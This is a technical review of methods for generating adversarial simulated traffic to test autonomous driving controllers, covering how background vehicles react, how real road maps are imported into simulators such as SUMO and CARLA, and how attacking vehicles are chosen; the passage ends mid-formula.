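# Generating adversarial traffic to test autonomous driving controllers: how methods compare in scale, interactivity and use of real maps

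## What an adversarial traffic test is, and what is being compared

An adversarial traffic test checks a driving controller, the software that drives a car, by surrounding a simulated car with badly behaved traffic. The controller may be a planner that is given the positions of nearby objects, or a full driving system that works from camera and laser data. The simulated car it drives is the tested vehicle (often called the "ego vehicle" in the literature), and all other simulated vehicles are background vehicles. An adversary is a background vehicle whose behaviour a person or search program has chosen to make the controller fail.

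Suppose the tested vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a car from the next lane cuts in 12 m ahead of it at 10 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so if neither car changes speed, they collide after 12/5 = 2.4 seconds. This is the time to collision, which *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines as the distance between the leading car's rear and the following car's front, divided by the difference in their speeds. It exists only while the following car is faster.

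A tester could write this cut-in by hand. Most of the research concerns programs that find such cases by search. Ding and colleagues describe a scenario $x$ as three sets of facts: the static surroundings (road shape, signs, lights), the starting state of everything that moves, and what each moving thing then does. If $F(x)$ is what the driving system does in scenario $x$, and $g$ is a score for how dangerous the outcome was, the search looks for settings $\theta$ of a scenario generator $p_\theta$ that make the expected danger as large as possible:

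$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta(x)}\left[\,g(F(x))\,\right]$$

*A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes testing as a loop with three steps: generating a scenario, executing it in the simulator, and evaluating the result, which guides the next attempt. The survey also distinguishes three levels of precision. "A slower car cuts in" is a functional scenario, a description in words. Adding ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 30 m and a speed of 5 to 15 m/s, makes it a logical scenario, a space of possibilities. A cut-in at 12 m and 10 m/s is a concrete scenario, one point in that space. Adversarial testing searches the space for points where the controller does badly.

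"Badly" also needs a definition. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a scenario as safety-critical if the tested vehicle causes or nearly causes a collision, or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one. A crash alone does not show that the vehicle drove badly, since an adversary can cause crashes that no driver could have prevented.

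*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), for example, tested two planners in nuPlan, a benchmark that starts simulations from recorded driving scenes. Each planner drove the tested vehicle and was treated as a black box. The experimenters picked one adversary per scene by hand, and a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into plausible paths, steered it into cutting in and braking. The remaining vehicles followed a simple car-following rule, and everything that was not a vehicle repeated its recorded motion. Over 25 scenes, both planners had at-fault collisions in 4% of runs without an adversary, compared with 23% and 26% with one.

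Each of the 25 scenes accounts for four percentage points, so the difference between the two planners is smaller than one scene, while the rise caused by the adversary is about five scenes. Pal and colleagues also concede that picking scenes by hand may have introduced some bias. Still, the planner with the better overall score in undisturbed traffic (84.65 against 80.49) scored worse under attack (53.96 against 67.29), so a ranking from ordinary driving may not hold when an adversary is present.

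### Why ordinary simulated driving finds failures slowly

The alternative to adversarial traffic is to simulate normal traffic, let the controller drive for a very long time and count the crashes. Simulated traffic can now match real traffic well enough for this. In a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, ordinary traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in five years of Michigan crash data, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). But at that rate, there is only one crash in roughly 340,000 miles. The random error in a count of $n$ rare events is about $\sqrt{n}$, so measuring a crash rate to within 10% takes around 100 crashes, or about 34 million miles for a controller that crashes as often as this traffic does.

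Deaths are far rarer, at one per 100 million miles for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, according to Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Zhong and colleagues cite a figure of more than 11 billion road miles to show with 95% confidence that an automated system is just 20% safer than the average human. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, reported that Waymo had simulated about 15 billion miles in total. They add that a change to the vehicle's configuration may mean starting the count again.

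Liu and Feng attribute the difficulty to how little safety information each ordinary mile provides. They consider training a neural network when only a fraction $\rho$ of the samples, which may be around one in a million, carries useful information about safety. Under an independence assumption, an estimate from all the samples has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of one that discards the uninformative samples. A standard remedy is importance sampling, which draws dangerous events more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. But its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which increases with every extra vehicle and second. For that reason, they wrote, most such methods could handle only short scenes with few road users.

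With an adversary, testers don't have to wait for dangerous situations to arise by chance. Pal and colleagues measured a collision rate of 23%, meaning that the tested vehicle collided in 23% of test runs. This figure can't be compared with a crash rate per mile, because the test alone doesn't measure how often real drivers would behave as the adversary did.

### Four things that go by the name of scale

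A method's scale can mean the number of adversaries it optimises, the number of vehicles that react during a run, the number of vehicles present, or the number of scenarios or simulated steps it runs per hour. These quantities vary almost independently, and increasing each one has its own drawbacks.

Adversaries take the most computation because a search has to choose their behaviour. If a path consists of one acceleration and one steering value at ten steps per second, eight seconds of driving takes 160 numbers for one adversary. Five adversaries take 800, and the search must also find which combinations work together. Reacting vehicles need computation at every step but no search, and with a simple enough rule they need very little. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) reports running about 100,000 such vehicles,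 none of them adversaries, in real time on an ordinary workstation. Vehicles that replay a recording need even less computation.

A scene with 50 vehicles and one adversary is large only in its vehicle count if the other 48 background vehicles replay a recording, because then at most one background vehicle, the adversary, reacts. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes only some background vehicles reactive. It scores each one on its distance from the tested vehicle, its relative speed and its difference in heading. The vehicles with the highest scores react, under a learned model, and the rest replay the log. This saves computation and keeps most of the scene close to what happened on the road.

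Throughput is the number of simulated steps per second of computing time, and a throughput figure needs to specify whether it counts scene steps or vehicle steps. A simulator that advances a 50-vehicle scene 1,000 times a second performs 1,000 scene steps or 50,000 vehicle steps per second, and either number could appear in an abstract. At ten scene steps per simulated second, a 15-second scenario takes 150 scene steps, so this simulator would finish 24,000 scenarios an hour.

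### How the other vehicles respond

In an open-loop test, the controller's plans do not affect the recorded scene, and the evaluation compares each plan with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change the simulated state it receives next. Other road users may or may not react to those actions, so *NuPlan* (2021), the first description of the benchmark, has separate reactive and non-reactive closed-loop tasks.

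In log replay, the non-reactive case, background vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. When the cut-in is replayed, a tested vehicle that is 30 m further back at the merge than in the recording has a gap of 42 m and faces no danger. If it is 15 m further forward, the merging car hits its side, though a real driver would have seen it. Such false collisions are common. *NuPlan* cites earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation arose because the replayed vehicles did not react.

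A second arrangement recomputes the adversary's path between runs. During a run, the adversary still follows a fixed path and does not respond to the tested vehicle. The search then moves the merge slightly earlier or closer, based on what the tested vehicle did, and the test is run again. After enough rounds, the path suits this particular controller. Ding and colleagues note that a scenario stored as a path is easier to control but less flexible than one stored as a driving policy.

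Next come vehicles that react by rule. The standard rule is the Intelligent Driver Model of Treiber and colleagues, which sets a car's acceleration from its own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap closes. In the simpler form that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, use, it reads:

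$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,(1-F-G), \qquad F=(v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad G=(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car accelerates towards its desired speed $v_0$ at a rate of at most $a$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how the acceleration falls as the car approaches that speed. In traffic, its acceleration also depends on how the actual gap compares with a desired gap $s^*$, which is made up of a standstill distance $s_0$, a time gap $T$ multiplied by the speed, and an allowance for closing speed that depends on the comfortable braking rate $b$. Kesting and colleagues' values for a car are $v_0$ = 120 km/h, $\delta$ = 4, $s_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.5 s, $a$ = 1.4 m/s² and $b$ = 2 m/s².

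For a driver of this kind behind the car that cuts in at 12 m, the desired gap is 2 + 22.5 + 22.4, or about 47 m. That is nearly four times the actual gap, so the formula gives a braking rate of about 20 m/s². Kesting and colleagues treat 8 m/s² as the limit for a real car. Braking at about 1 m/s² would prevent a collision here if it began at once and the car in front held its speed. Kesting and colleagues report the same overreaction in a milder case. When a car merges 10 m ahead and both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, the time to collision is infinite, yet the model brakes at the 8 m/s² limit. Their modified version brakes at no more than 2 m/s².

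The model's second weakness is that it responds only to the car in front. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning* that these vehicles keep to the centre of their lane in nuPlan, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their logged movements because their behaviour is hard to model. Treiber and colleagues designed the model to be free of collisions, and it is in a single lane. On nuPlan's hard scenes, though, Peng and colleagues measured a collision rate for the tested vehicle of 2.33% with this traffic, against 1.53% with plain replay. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that simple rules and replay are still the usual way to move background traffic in popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA.

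The last kind is learned reaction. A model trained on recorded driving chooses each vehicle's next motion from the current scene, and an added objective makes the traffic adversarial by pushing one vehicle towards conflict. If the tested vehicle slows before the cut-in, this adversary can slow down too and still merge 12 m ahead. Frequent updating matters a great deal. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, a diffusion model that did not update its vehicles frame by frame had a collision rate of 8.92% with the tested vehicle, compared with 1.45% for their own reactive model, with no adversary in either case. Reactive traffic makes tests less repeatable, because two controllers that drive differently will meet different attacks.

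The choice among these kinds can change the result of a test. *CaRL* (2025) reports that on nuPlan, the recorded human path, used in place of a controller, scores 93.5 in replayed traffic and 80.3 among Intelligent Driver Model vehicles. The path is the same in both tests, so the score probably drops because the rule-based vehicles drift away from the recording and a fixed path cannot adapt to them.

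Changing the traffic can also change how planners rank. On the hard scenes, Peng and colleagues found that PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, beat PlanTF, a neural network trained to imitate human drivers, by 75.19 to 60.34 in Intelligent Driver Model traffic. With their learned traffic, PlanTF won by 73.41 to 67.33. They take this as a sign that the learned traffic gives a fairer test. Its distribution of times to collision was much closer to the recorded one, which supports their case on realism. But planners may also do best among vehicles that drive the way they do, which would fit the finding that four of the five learned planners gained from the switch and both rule-based ones lost.

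### No control, partial control, full control

In *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation*, Ransiek, Reis and colleagues (2024) sort tests by how many road users make their own decisions. Here is how their classes apply to the cut-in in a scene of 50 vehicles (the tested vehicle, the car that cuts in and 48 bystanders).

| Class | What happens in the cut-in scene |
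|---|---|
| No control | The car that cuts in and all 48 bystanders replay the log |
| Partial control, two-objects | The car that cuts in makes decisions; there are no bystanders |
| Partial control, mixed-traffic | The car that cuts in makes decisions; the bystanders replay the log |
| Full control, agent-centric | All 49 background vehicles decide separately, by the same rule or different ones |
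| Full control, scene-centric | One model produces the motion of the background vehicles jointly |

Scene-centric control is meant to produce realistic interaction, since the model works out the motions together. Agent-centric control makes it easy to mix driver types, such as one aggressive driver among ordinary ones. Partial control can be used for the scenarios defined in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, in which a single vehicle must force an interaction with the automated one.

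In their survey of work up to 2024, Ransiek and colleagues class 15 learned methods as purely adversarial. Seven of these have only one other vehicle in the scene, six surround the adversary with replayed traffic, and two give every vehicle a decision-making system. Methods that pair an adversary with reacting neighbours form a separate group, nearly all of which falls under full control.

The classes count decision-makers, so a test with full control may have 49 adversaries or none. They also fit mixed cases awkwardly, such as the test by Pal and colleagues, which has full control over vehicles and none over pedestrians. Ransiek and colleagues separately list four sources of behaviour: replay, rules, learned models, and language models that turn a written description into driving. The language models tended to be too slow to choose low-level actions during a run.

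### Three ways to use a map

Some simulators come with built-in maps, often of invented places. These are convenient and the same for everyone, but Karnchanachari and colleagues say that CARLA, for example, lacks the realism of real-world maps. Datasets of recorded driving come with maps of the places where the recording cars drove, often cropped to the surroundings of each scene. nuPlan's maps cover parts of Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, with lanes, crosswalks and stop lines marked by hand. Testers can also choose the place themselves by importing any map file in a format the simulator can read.

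"Uses real maps" can describe the second way or the third, and the difference matters to anyone testing a particular junction. The way a map is used also limits how traffic can be generated. Log replay works only where somebody has recorded a log. The Intelligent Driver Model needs little more than a lane to follow and a car ahead, so it can run on almost any imported road. A learned model falls between the two because it can generate motion on an unfamiliar map, but that motion is based on patterns from the roads in its training data.

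## Getting a real road map into the test

To simulate a car following a lane, a simulator needs data on where the lane runs, which lanes it leads into and who gives way at the end. A downloaded street map contains only part of this. A conversion program fills in the rest, largely from default values and guesses, and a wrong guess can cause a jam or a crash that the driving controller did not cause.

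Suppose a tester wants to stage the cut-in near a real junction, where a side street crosses a divided road at traffic lights. The usual free source of map data is OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. The tester downloads the area and runs netconvert, which converts map files into road networks for SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

### What the map formats contain

OpenStreetMap stores a road as a line of points with labels such as its class and speed limit. A SUMO network describes one-way road sections between junctions, along with their lanes, permitted connections and signal programs. OpenDRIVE, an industry standard, describes a road by a reference line made of mathematical curves and gives the width of each lane along it. Lanelet2 builds roads from short pieces of lane, each with a left and a right boundary, and attaches traffic rules to them. CommonRoad, a collection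 of benchmark problems for motion planners, uses pieces of lane too, but its files can also include other road users' movements and the tested vehicle's start and goal.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) assessed the first four of these formats in *Choose Your Simulator Wisely*, a review of open-source simulators. The table gives their assessment, with CommonRoad added.

| Format | Strong on | Weak on |
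|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | Road layout, fixed obstacles and areas, worldwide | Exact lane shapes, because it works from centre lines |
| SUMO network | Links between roads and junctions, traffic rules | Detailed road shape, irregular obstacles |
| OpenDRIVE | Precise road shape, clear documentation | Traffic control, meaning of road features |
| Lanelet2 | Precise road shape, adaptable traffic rules | No companion format for moving road users |
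| CommonRoad | Roads, traffic and planning task together | Not a format that netconvert can import |

The verdict on OpenDRIVE's traffic control seems too harsh. According to SUMO's *OpenDRIVE* page, the format records each signal's position and the lanes it controls, and can group signals under one controller. According to CARLA's *Maps and navigation* page, CARLA, a 3D simulator, also reads traffic signs from OpenDRIVE files and turns them into objects that a program can look up. OpenDRIVE does lack the outline of a junction, so the importing program has to construct it from the roads that meet there.

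### From a street map to roads that cars can drive

**Lanes and speeds.** netconvert first projects latitude and longitude onto a flat grid in metres. It then reads each road's number of lanes and speed limit if a volunteer has entered them, and otherwise takes both from the road's class. According to SUMO's *OpenStreetMap* page, the developers set these class values ad hoc and have not verified them. Gaps in the lane data are common. Jakob (2020), answering a user on SUMO's mailing list, called them a possible "major source of jamming". They can also make the cut-in impossible, because if the file shows one lane where the road has two, the adversary has no lane to cut in from. Motorway ramps often lack their acceleration lanes too, and netconvert adds these by guesswork if the tester turns on that option.

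**Connections and right of way.** By default, netconvert reads only turn bans from OpenStreetMap and guesses which lanes connect. An extra option makes it use the lane arrows recorded in the map, but if only some lanes have them, it treats the others as straight-on lanes. If volunteers recorded the left-turn arrow on our divided road but missed the right-turn arrow, simulated cars will drive straight on from a lane where real cars must turn. Netconvert also uses a default procedure to set right of way, unless the tester sets the junction type. A separate option is required for left-hand traffic.

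The divided road causes a further problem because OpenStreetMap draws its two carriageways as separate lines. netconvert builds a junction where the side street meets each line, with a short piece of road between them. If that piece is 15 m long and each waiting car takes up 7 m, the third car blocks the junction behind it. SUMO's developers warn of jams and even deadlocks at such places. netconvert can merge neighbouring junctions automatically, but it can't handle some complex clusters and sometimes merges junctions that should stay apart, so someone has to check the result.

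**Traffic lights.** Volunteers often mark signals on the approach to a junction rather than at the junction itself. With the right option, netconvert puts lights at a junction if every incoming road has a signal within 25 m. A single service road without one prevents this unless the tester allows exceptions. The timings are even less reliable. According to SUMO's documentation, netconvert guesses the signal programs in almost all cases, and they differ from the real ones. The defaults listed on SUMO's *netconvert* page include a fixed 90-second cycle. CARLA has its own OpenStreetMap converter, which imports traffic lights only if the tester turns that option on, according to CARLA's *Generate maps with OpenStreetMap* page.

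Each vehicle needs a starting position on a lane, a heading along it, and enough room to avoid an immediate crash. A car that starts at 15 m/s only 5 m behind a stationary one would have to brake at 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m/s² to avoid hitting it. At Kesting and colleagues' limit of 8 m/s², it needs about 14 m to stop, even with no reaction time. If the generator places the cars closer together than that, the resulting crash reflects the map set-up rather than the controller.

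By default, netconvert warns about bends sharper than 99 degrees, turning radii under 9 m and slopes above 10%. These checks don't show whether a car can get from the start of the planned route to its end. To find out, the tester can search the network of lane connections for a path, then have the controller drive the route once without other traffic and once with ordinary traffic. If the controller gets stuck on the empty road, either the map has an error or the controller has a basic fault. A jam that forms before any adversary appears is probably caused by the junctions or signals.

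The edge of the map also needs checking. In CARLA, roads from OpenStreetMap end abruptly at the border, and the traffic program would crash if a vehicle had no road ahead. CARLA's OpenStreetMap mode therefore removes such vehicles by default, so an adversary that reaches the border before the tested vehicle does can vanish in the middle of an attack.

The CommonRoad project's Scenario Factory automates much of the work of turning a real map into a test. It selects junctions from OpenStreetMap, converts them into lanelets (CommonRoad's short lane segments) and uses the traffic simulator SUMO to generate traffic on them. This gives testers many different real road layouts, but they can inspect a smaller share by hand as the number of junctions grows.

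### What gets lost on the way

An OpenDRIVE file made from a survey avoids many of these guesses because it already contains lane shapes and junction links. SUMO's import tool, netconvert, discards some of that detail. It replaces curves with short straight lines and generates new junction outlines. By default, it also drops shoulders, borders, sidewalks and restricted lanes. The missing shoulders can distort an adversarial test, because a collision that a real driver could have avoided by swerving onto the shoulder becomes unavoidable in the simulator.

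Mirko, in *OpenDrive conversions to .net.xml*, another reply on SUMO's mailing list, explains that SUMO also cannot vary the width within a lane and that its importer supports only some of OpenDRIVE's elements. The workaround, according to *Guidance on Exporting as OpenDRIVE (.xodr)* (2025), is to split the road wherever the width changes. A lane that narrows smoothly from 3.5 m to 2.5 m could then become five pieces in steps of 20 cm. These steps probably don't matter for counting traffic, but the outcome of a close pass in a narrowing lane may depend on less than 20 cm.

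netconvert only partly preserves a map's signals. It combines the car signals into one traffic light per junction and skips those for pedestrians and cyclists. It can try to keep OpenDRIVE's own signal groups, but the resulting program may be invalid. The standard ties a signal to the road it controls, but some older files place it on the sidewalk, where the pole stands. netconvert has an option to ignore signals placed this way.

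Elevation is the weakest part of importing a map from OpenStreetMap. Few points in OpenStreetMap have a recorded height, and SUMO's developers still class height import as experimental. Labels show which of two crossing roads is on top, but not by how many metres, so netconvert has to estimate. SUMO's *Including Elevation Data in a Network* page lists better sources, including OpenDRIVE files and separate height maps. Missing height data may not affect a planner that works in two dimensions, but a full driving system with cameras and lasers will be tested on a flat road where the real one has a crest that hides the car ahead.

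netconvert can also write OpenDRIVE, but a file that has passed through SUMO and back does not regain its shoulders or its original curves.

CARLA, by contrast, adds things to maps. It can build a plain 3D road, without buildings or scenery, directly from an OpenDRIVE file. According to CARLA's *OpenDRIVE standalone mode* page, it makes lanes slightly wider at junctions and puts visible walls along the edges of the road. The wider lanes give the tested vehicle extra room where paths cross, and the walls turn a harmless excursion off the road into a collision. Any error in the file carries over into the simulation. CARLA's *Digital Twin Tool* page describes an experimental tool that fills the land between OpenStreetMap roads with generated buildings. Because the buildings are invented, the views around corners are too.

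### Which simulators accept which maps

Published comparisons of simulators disagree about map support, even when the same researcher leads them. Li and colleagues' review lists custom maps as supported by both SMARTS, a simulator for training many driving agents together, and Waymax, Waymo's simulator for recorded scenes. *Tactics2D* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the team's own simulator, lists both as lacking that support.

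The review looks right about SMARTS. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) write in *SMARTS* that a map can be as small as one intersection or as big as a city, and that SUMO supplies the background traffic. The review also lists SUMO networks among the formats SMARTS reads, so SMARTS should be able to use a junction that netconvert can import.

The review lists no public map format for Waymax. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) describes V-Max, a training framework built on Waymax that runs nuPlan scenes as well as Waymo's. Waymax can evidently use other maps once someone has converted them to the data structure it expects.

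The review lists OpenDRIVE but not OpenStreetMap for CARLA. This is out of date or incomplete, because CARLA can use OpenStreetMap data through the conversion tool described above. The table below combines these sources.

| Simulator | Maps in normal use | Way in for the tester's own junction |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO | Whatever area the tester imports | OpenStreetMap, OpenDRIVE, several traffic-planning formats |
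| CARLA | Built-in towns | OpenDRIVE, or OpenStreetMap after conversion |
| MetaDrive | Generated roads and recorded scenes | OpenDRIVE, by CARLA's method |
| SMARTS | One intersection up to a city | SUMO network |
| nuPlan | Parts of four recorded cities | No public format |
| Waymax | Recorded Waymo scenes | No public format; conversion to its data structure |
| CommonRoad | Its own scenario files | SUMO, OpenStreetMap, OpenDRIVE, Lanelet2 |

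Only CommonRoad reads all four public map formats the review assessed, though Li, Zhang and colleagues say its modules fit together badly and run inefficiently. SUMO is more commonly used, and SMARTS and several other tools rely on it for maps, traffic or both.

SMARTS also has a way to reduce the computation needed for a city-sized map. SUMO moves the traffic except in small regions called bubbles, which the tester marks out, for instance around one difficult left turn. When a background vehicle enters a bubble, a more elaborate driving agent takes over. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one computer could run the traffic of an entire city while others run the agents inside the bubbles. All of these vehicles can react, but none is adversarial unless the tester puts an adversary in a bubble.

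### Recorded scenes and their edges

Testers who use recorded driving avoid most of the conversion steps when the map comes with the recording, but each dataset has its own file structure. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which covers more than 570 hours of driving in six US cities, stores the map and movements in a single file. Other datasets come without maps or with maps that may not be distributed, so Li and colleagues drew maps for several of them by hand.

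ScenarioNet deals with this by translating every dataset into one common scene format, so a simulator needs to read only that format. It stores lanes and road lines as lists of points, each road user as a series of positions over time, and the state of the traffic lights. With three datasets and four simulators, direct translation would take twelve converters, while a common format takes seven, three to write it and four to read it. MetaDrive uses ScenarioNet to load Waymo, nuPlan and Argoverse scenes. ScenarioMax extends the same approach, and both V-Max and BehaviorBench, a benchmark from Distelzweig and colleagues, use ScenarioMax to combine Waymo and nuPlan data.

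A simulator may not use everything in a map file, even if the file is in a common format. BehaviorBench does not yet handle traffic lights or stop signs, as Distelzweig and colleagues acknowledge. They reduce the problem by removing each vehicle from the scene once it reaches its goal.

A common format also cannot enlarge the scene. *TrafficGen* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2022) cropped each 20-second Waymo scene to a square with 120 m sides around the recording car. At 15 m/s, a tested vehicle that starts in the centre and drives straight towards one side leaves the square after four seconds. If the cut-in comes at once and neither car reacts, they collide after 2.4 seconds, which leaves 1.6 seconds for any consequences, such as a second collision from behind. Driving at that speed for the full 20 seconds requires 300 m of road.

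The recorded traffic also has gaps, because other vehicles block the recording car's view and the recording car drives past or away from many of the vehicles it records. Feng and colleagues found that only 30% of the tracks in the Waymo data last more than ten seconds and only 12% cover the whole scene. In log replay, most vehicles therefore appear late, vanish early or both.

### Filling a map with vehicles

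TrafficGen, Feng and colleagues' model, learns from these fragments how to place vehicles on a map, even an empty one. It first cuts every lane into short regions, up to about 1,000 on a complex map. A neural network then weights each region by how likely it is to contain a vehicle, and the program picks one at random according to these weights. Within that region, it draws the vehicle's exact position, heading, speed and size, each from a mixture of ten bell curves. After adding the vehicle, it recalculates all the weights, so the placement of each new vehicle depends on those already there. It repeats the process until it reaches the number of vehicles the user asked for.

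To train this part, Feng and colleagues hid some vehicles in recorded scenes and had the network restore them. They also excluded vehicles more than 5 m from a lane centre or pointing more than 90 degrees away from the lane's direction. This removes recording errors, but TrafficGen will therefore not generate a car driving the wrong way, which an adversarial tester might well want.

A second part generates the movements. For each vehicle, it proposes several future paths with probabilities, picks one at random, follows only the beginning of it, and then proposes new paths from the updated scene. Over nine seconds of driving, 7.5% of vehicles collided when the program chose a path only once, and 4.9% when it chose again every second. The average distance from the recorded path hardly changed (1.55 m against 1.56 m), so path error alone would not have shown the improvement.

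When Feng and colleagues load the finished scene into MetaDrive, every background vehicle follows its generated path while the Intelligent Driver Model sets its speed. The vehicles can therefore brake for the tested vehicle but cannot steer around it. TrafficGen controls all background vehicles, uses crops of Waymo maps, and includes no adversaries.

### Does learned traffic travel well?

An imported map covers a different place from the maps in the training data, and it is cruder. Either difference could make a learned traffic model less realistic.

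A traffic model trained in one place is likely to work less well in another. Li and colleagues analysed the public driving datasets for Tactics2D and found that speeds and steering angles vary significantly between maps, and even more between cities. A model trained on traffic at wide American junctions may use the same turning speeds at a narrow European one.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues gives some indication of how a cruder map would affect the generated traffic. They removed the traffic lights from TrafficGen's input and measured how far the generated vehicles departed from the recorded ones. On a scale where zero means identical distributions, the mismatch in speed rose from 0.160 to 0.184 and the mismatch in position from 0.119 to 0.132. Netconvert's guessed signal programs will often be wrong, and wrong lights could increase the mismatch as much as missing ones, or more.

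Neither finding measures the transfer itself. Feng and colleagues tested TrafficGen on 1,000 scenes held out from training, but those scenes came from the same Waymo dataset as the training scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues' measurements of realism have the same limitation. On Waymo's validation scenes, SMART, a model trained to imitate Waymo's recorded traffic, scored 0.74 for realism, compared with 0.80 for the real recordings and 0.67 for the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule that needs no training data. These figures don't show how much of SMART's 0.07 advantage over that rule would remain on an imported map.

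The closest measurement of transfer is for driving agents rather than traffic models. Feng and colleagues trained agents on different kinds of scenes and tested them all on 100 real ones. Agents trained on artificial roads with rule-based traffic reached their destination in 31% of the test scenes, compared with 60% for agents trained on recorded scenes and 62% for those trained on scenes generated by TrafficGen. But the artificial scenes differed from the others in both roads and traffic, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A cleaner test of a traffic model would train it without data from one city, then score its realism there on both the surveyed map and a map converted from OpenStreetMap. The score on the surveyed map would show the effect of unfamiliar roads, and the drop on the converted map would show the effect of conversion.

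### Three maps of one test site

Some tests need several maps of the same place at once. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe such a set-up for the Mcity test site in *TeraSim*. Their TeraSim simulator, built on SUMO, generates the background traffic. A CARLA model of the site produces the camera and laser data and moves the tested vehicle. The driving controller, Autoware, is an open-source driving system with its own Lanelet2 map of the site.

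During a run, CARLA sends the tested vehicle's position to TeraSim, which returns the positions of the other road users. CARLA places them in its 3D model and generates sensor data. Autoware processes the data and returns throttle, brake and steering commands. CARLA then moves the car, and the cycle repeats. The programs exchange positions and speeds, so this works only if a given pair of coordinates refers to the same spot on the same lane in all three maps.

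That agreement is easy to break. When netconvert imports a map, it shifts all the coordinates by default, and the positions won't fit CARLA's model until someone undoes or accounts for the shift. A car 1.85 m wide in the middle of a 3.65 m lane has only 0.9 m to spare on each side. If the SUMO network lies 1 m to one side of the Lanelet2 map, a background vehicle in the middle of its SUMO lane will appear to Autoware to be 10 cm over the line, and Autoware may brake for a cut-in that is not happening. Signals must match too, because a light that is green in SUMO and red in CARLA will send two streams of traffic into each other.

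Sun and colleagues automatically check the format of every message before it is sent and after it arrives, but a correctly formatted position that is 1 m off will still pass. Delay can cause similar errors because each program runs at its own rate. For a car travelling at 15 m/s, a position that is a tenth of a second old is 1.5 m off. Testers can use a parked car to distinguish delay from a mismatch between the maps, because delay only affects the positions of moving cars. If the parked car's position differs between the maps, the maps don't match.

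Sun and colleagues did their largest experiment, about 6,000 runs, without CARLA. They used Autoware's own simpler simulator to move the car, and gave Autoware's planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. This leaves one fewer map to keep aligned, but the runs test only the planner, not perception.

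## Choosing which vehicles attack, and how many

Most methods make one vehicle the adversary, even in a crowded scene. *SaFeR* (2026), for example, controls a single "critical background vehicle". *LD-Scene* (2025) steers one adversary towards the tested vehicle and uses separate guidance to keep the rest of the traffic realistic.

Using only a few attacking vehicles reduces the computation needed. In the cut-in scene with 50 vehicles, there are 49 ways to choose one adversary, 1,176 ways to choose two and 18,424 ways to choose three, and each choice needs its own search for dangerous paths. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluation as Evolution* that controlling every vehicle in dense traffic often makes the background traffic less realistic. A crash is also easier to explain when only one vehicle was driving abnormally.

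A method built for one adversary can produce several by running more than once. *Challenger* (2025) runs again on its finished scene with a different vehicle as the adversary and keeps the first one's path fixed, so only the second adversary can adapt to the other. Planning both together allows them to cooperate, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) gives examples in which two adversaries jointly restrict the tested planner, such as during a right-turn merge.

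### Rules for picking an adversary

Pal and colleagues picked their adversaries by hand, which is practical for 25 scenes but not for thousands. Automatically picking the vehicle with the shortest time to collision could miss the best adversary, which may pose no danger until its path changes. This is because time to collision is calculated as if every vehicle will keep moving as it is now.

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of choosing the attacking vehicle in a left turn across oncoming traffic. The time-to-collision rule picked a car entering from the right. The "kinetic field" rule, which estimates how strongly each moving vehicle affects the tested vehicle's safety, picked a car in the next lane. Neither car caused a collision. The paper's own method picked the oncoming car, which did cause one.

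The best choice of adversary can also change during a run, for example if the tested vehicle slows down before the cut-in and the attacking car pulls away. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore use a learned selector that rescores the surrounding vehicles at every step. A new adversary takes over only after it has had the highest score for several consecutive frames, so a brief spike doesn't interrupt an attack. In validation, the vehicle labelled as the adversary was among the selector's top three in 97.8% of cases, although only one vehicle attacks at a time. The adversary changed in 12–16% of runs, and in the rest, choosing once at the start would have given the same result.

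Guo and colleagues choose from a graph of interactions. They first simulate the scene without an attack. At each moment, every pair of vehicles $i$ and $j$ gets a risk weight based on its time to collision (TTC):

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\tau_{\max}-\mathrm{TTC}_{ij}}{\beta}\right)}$$

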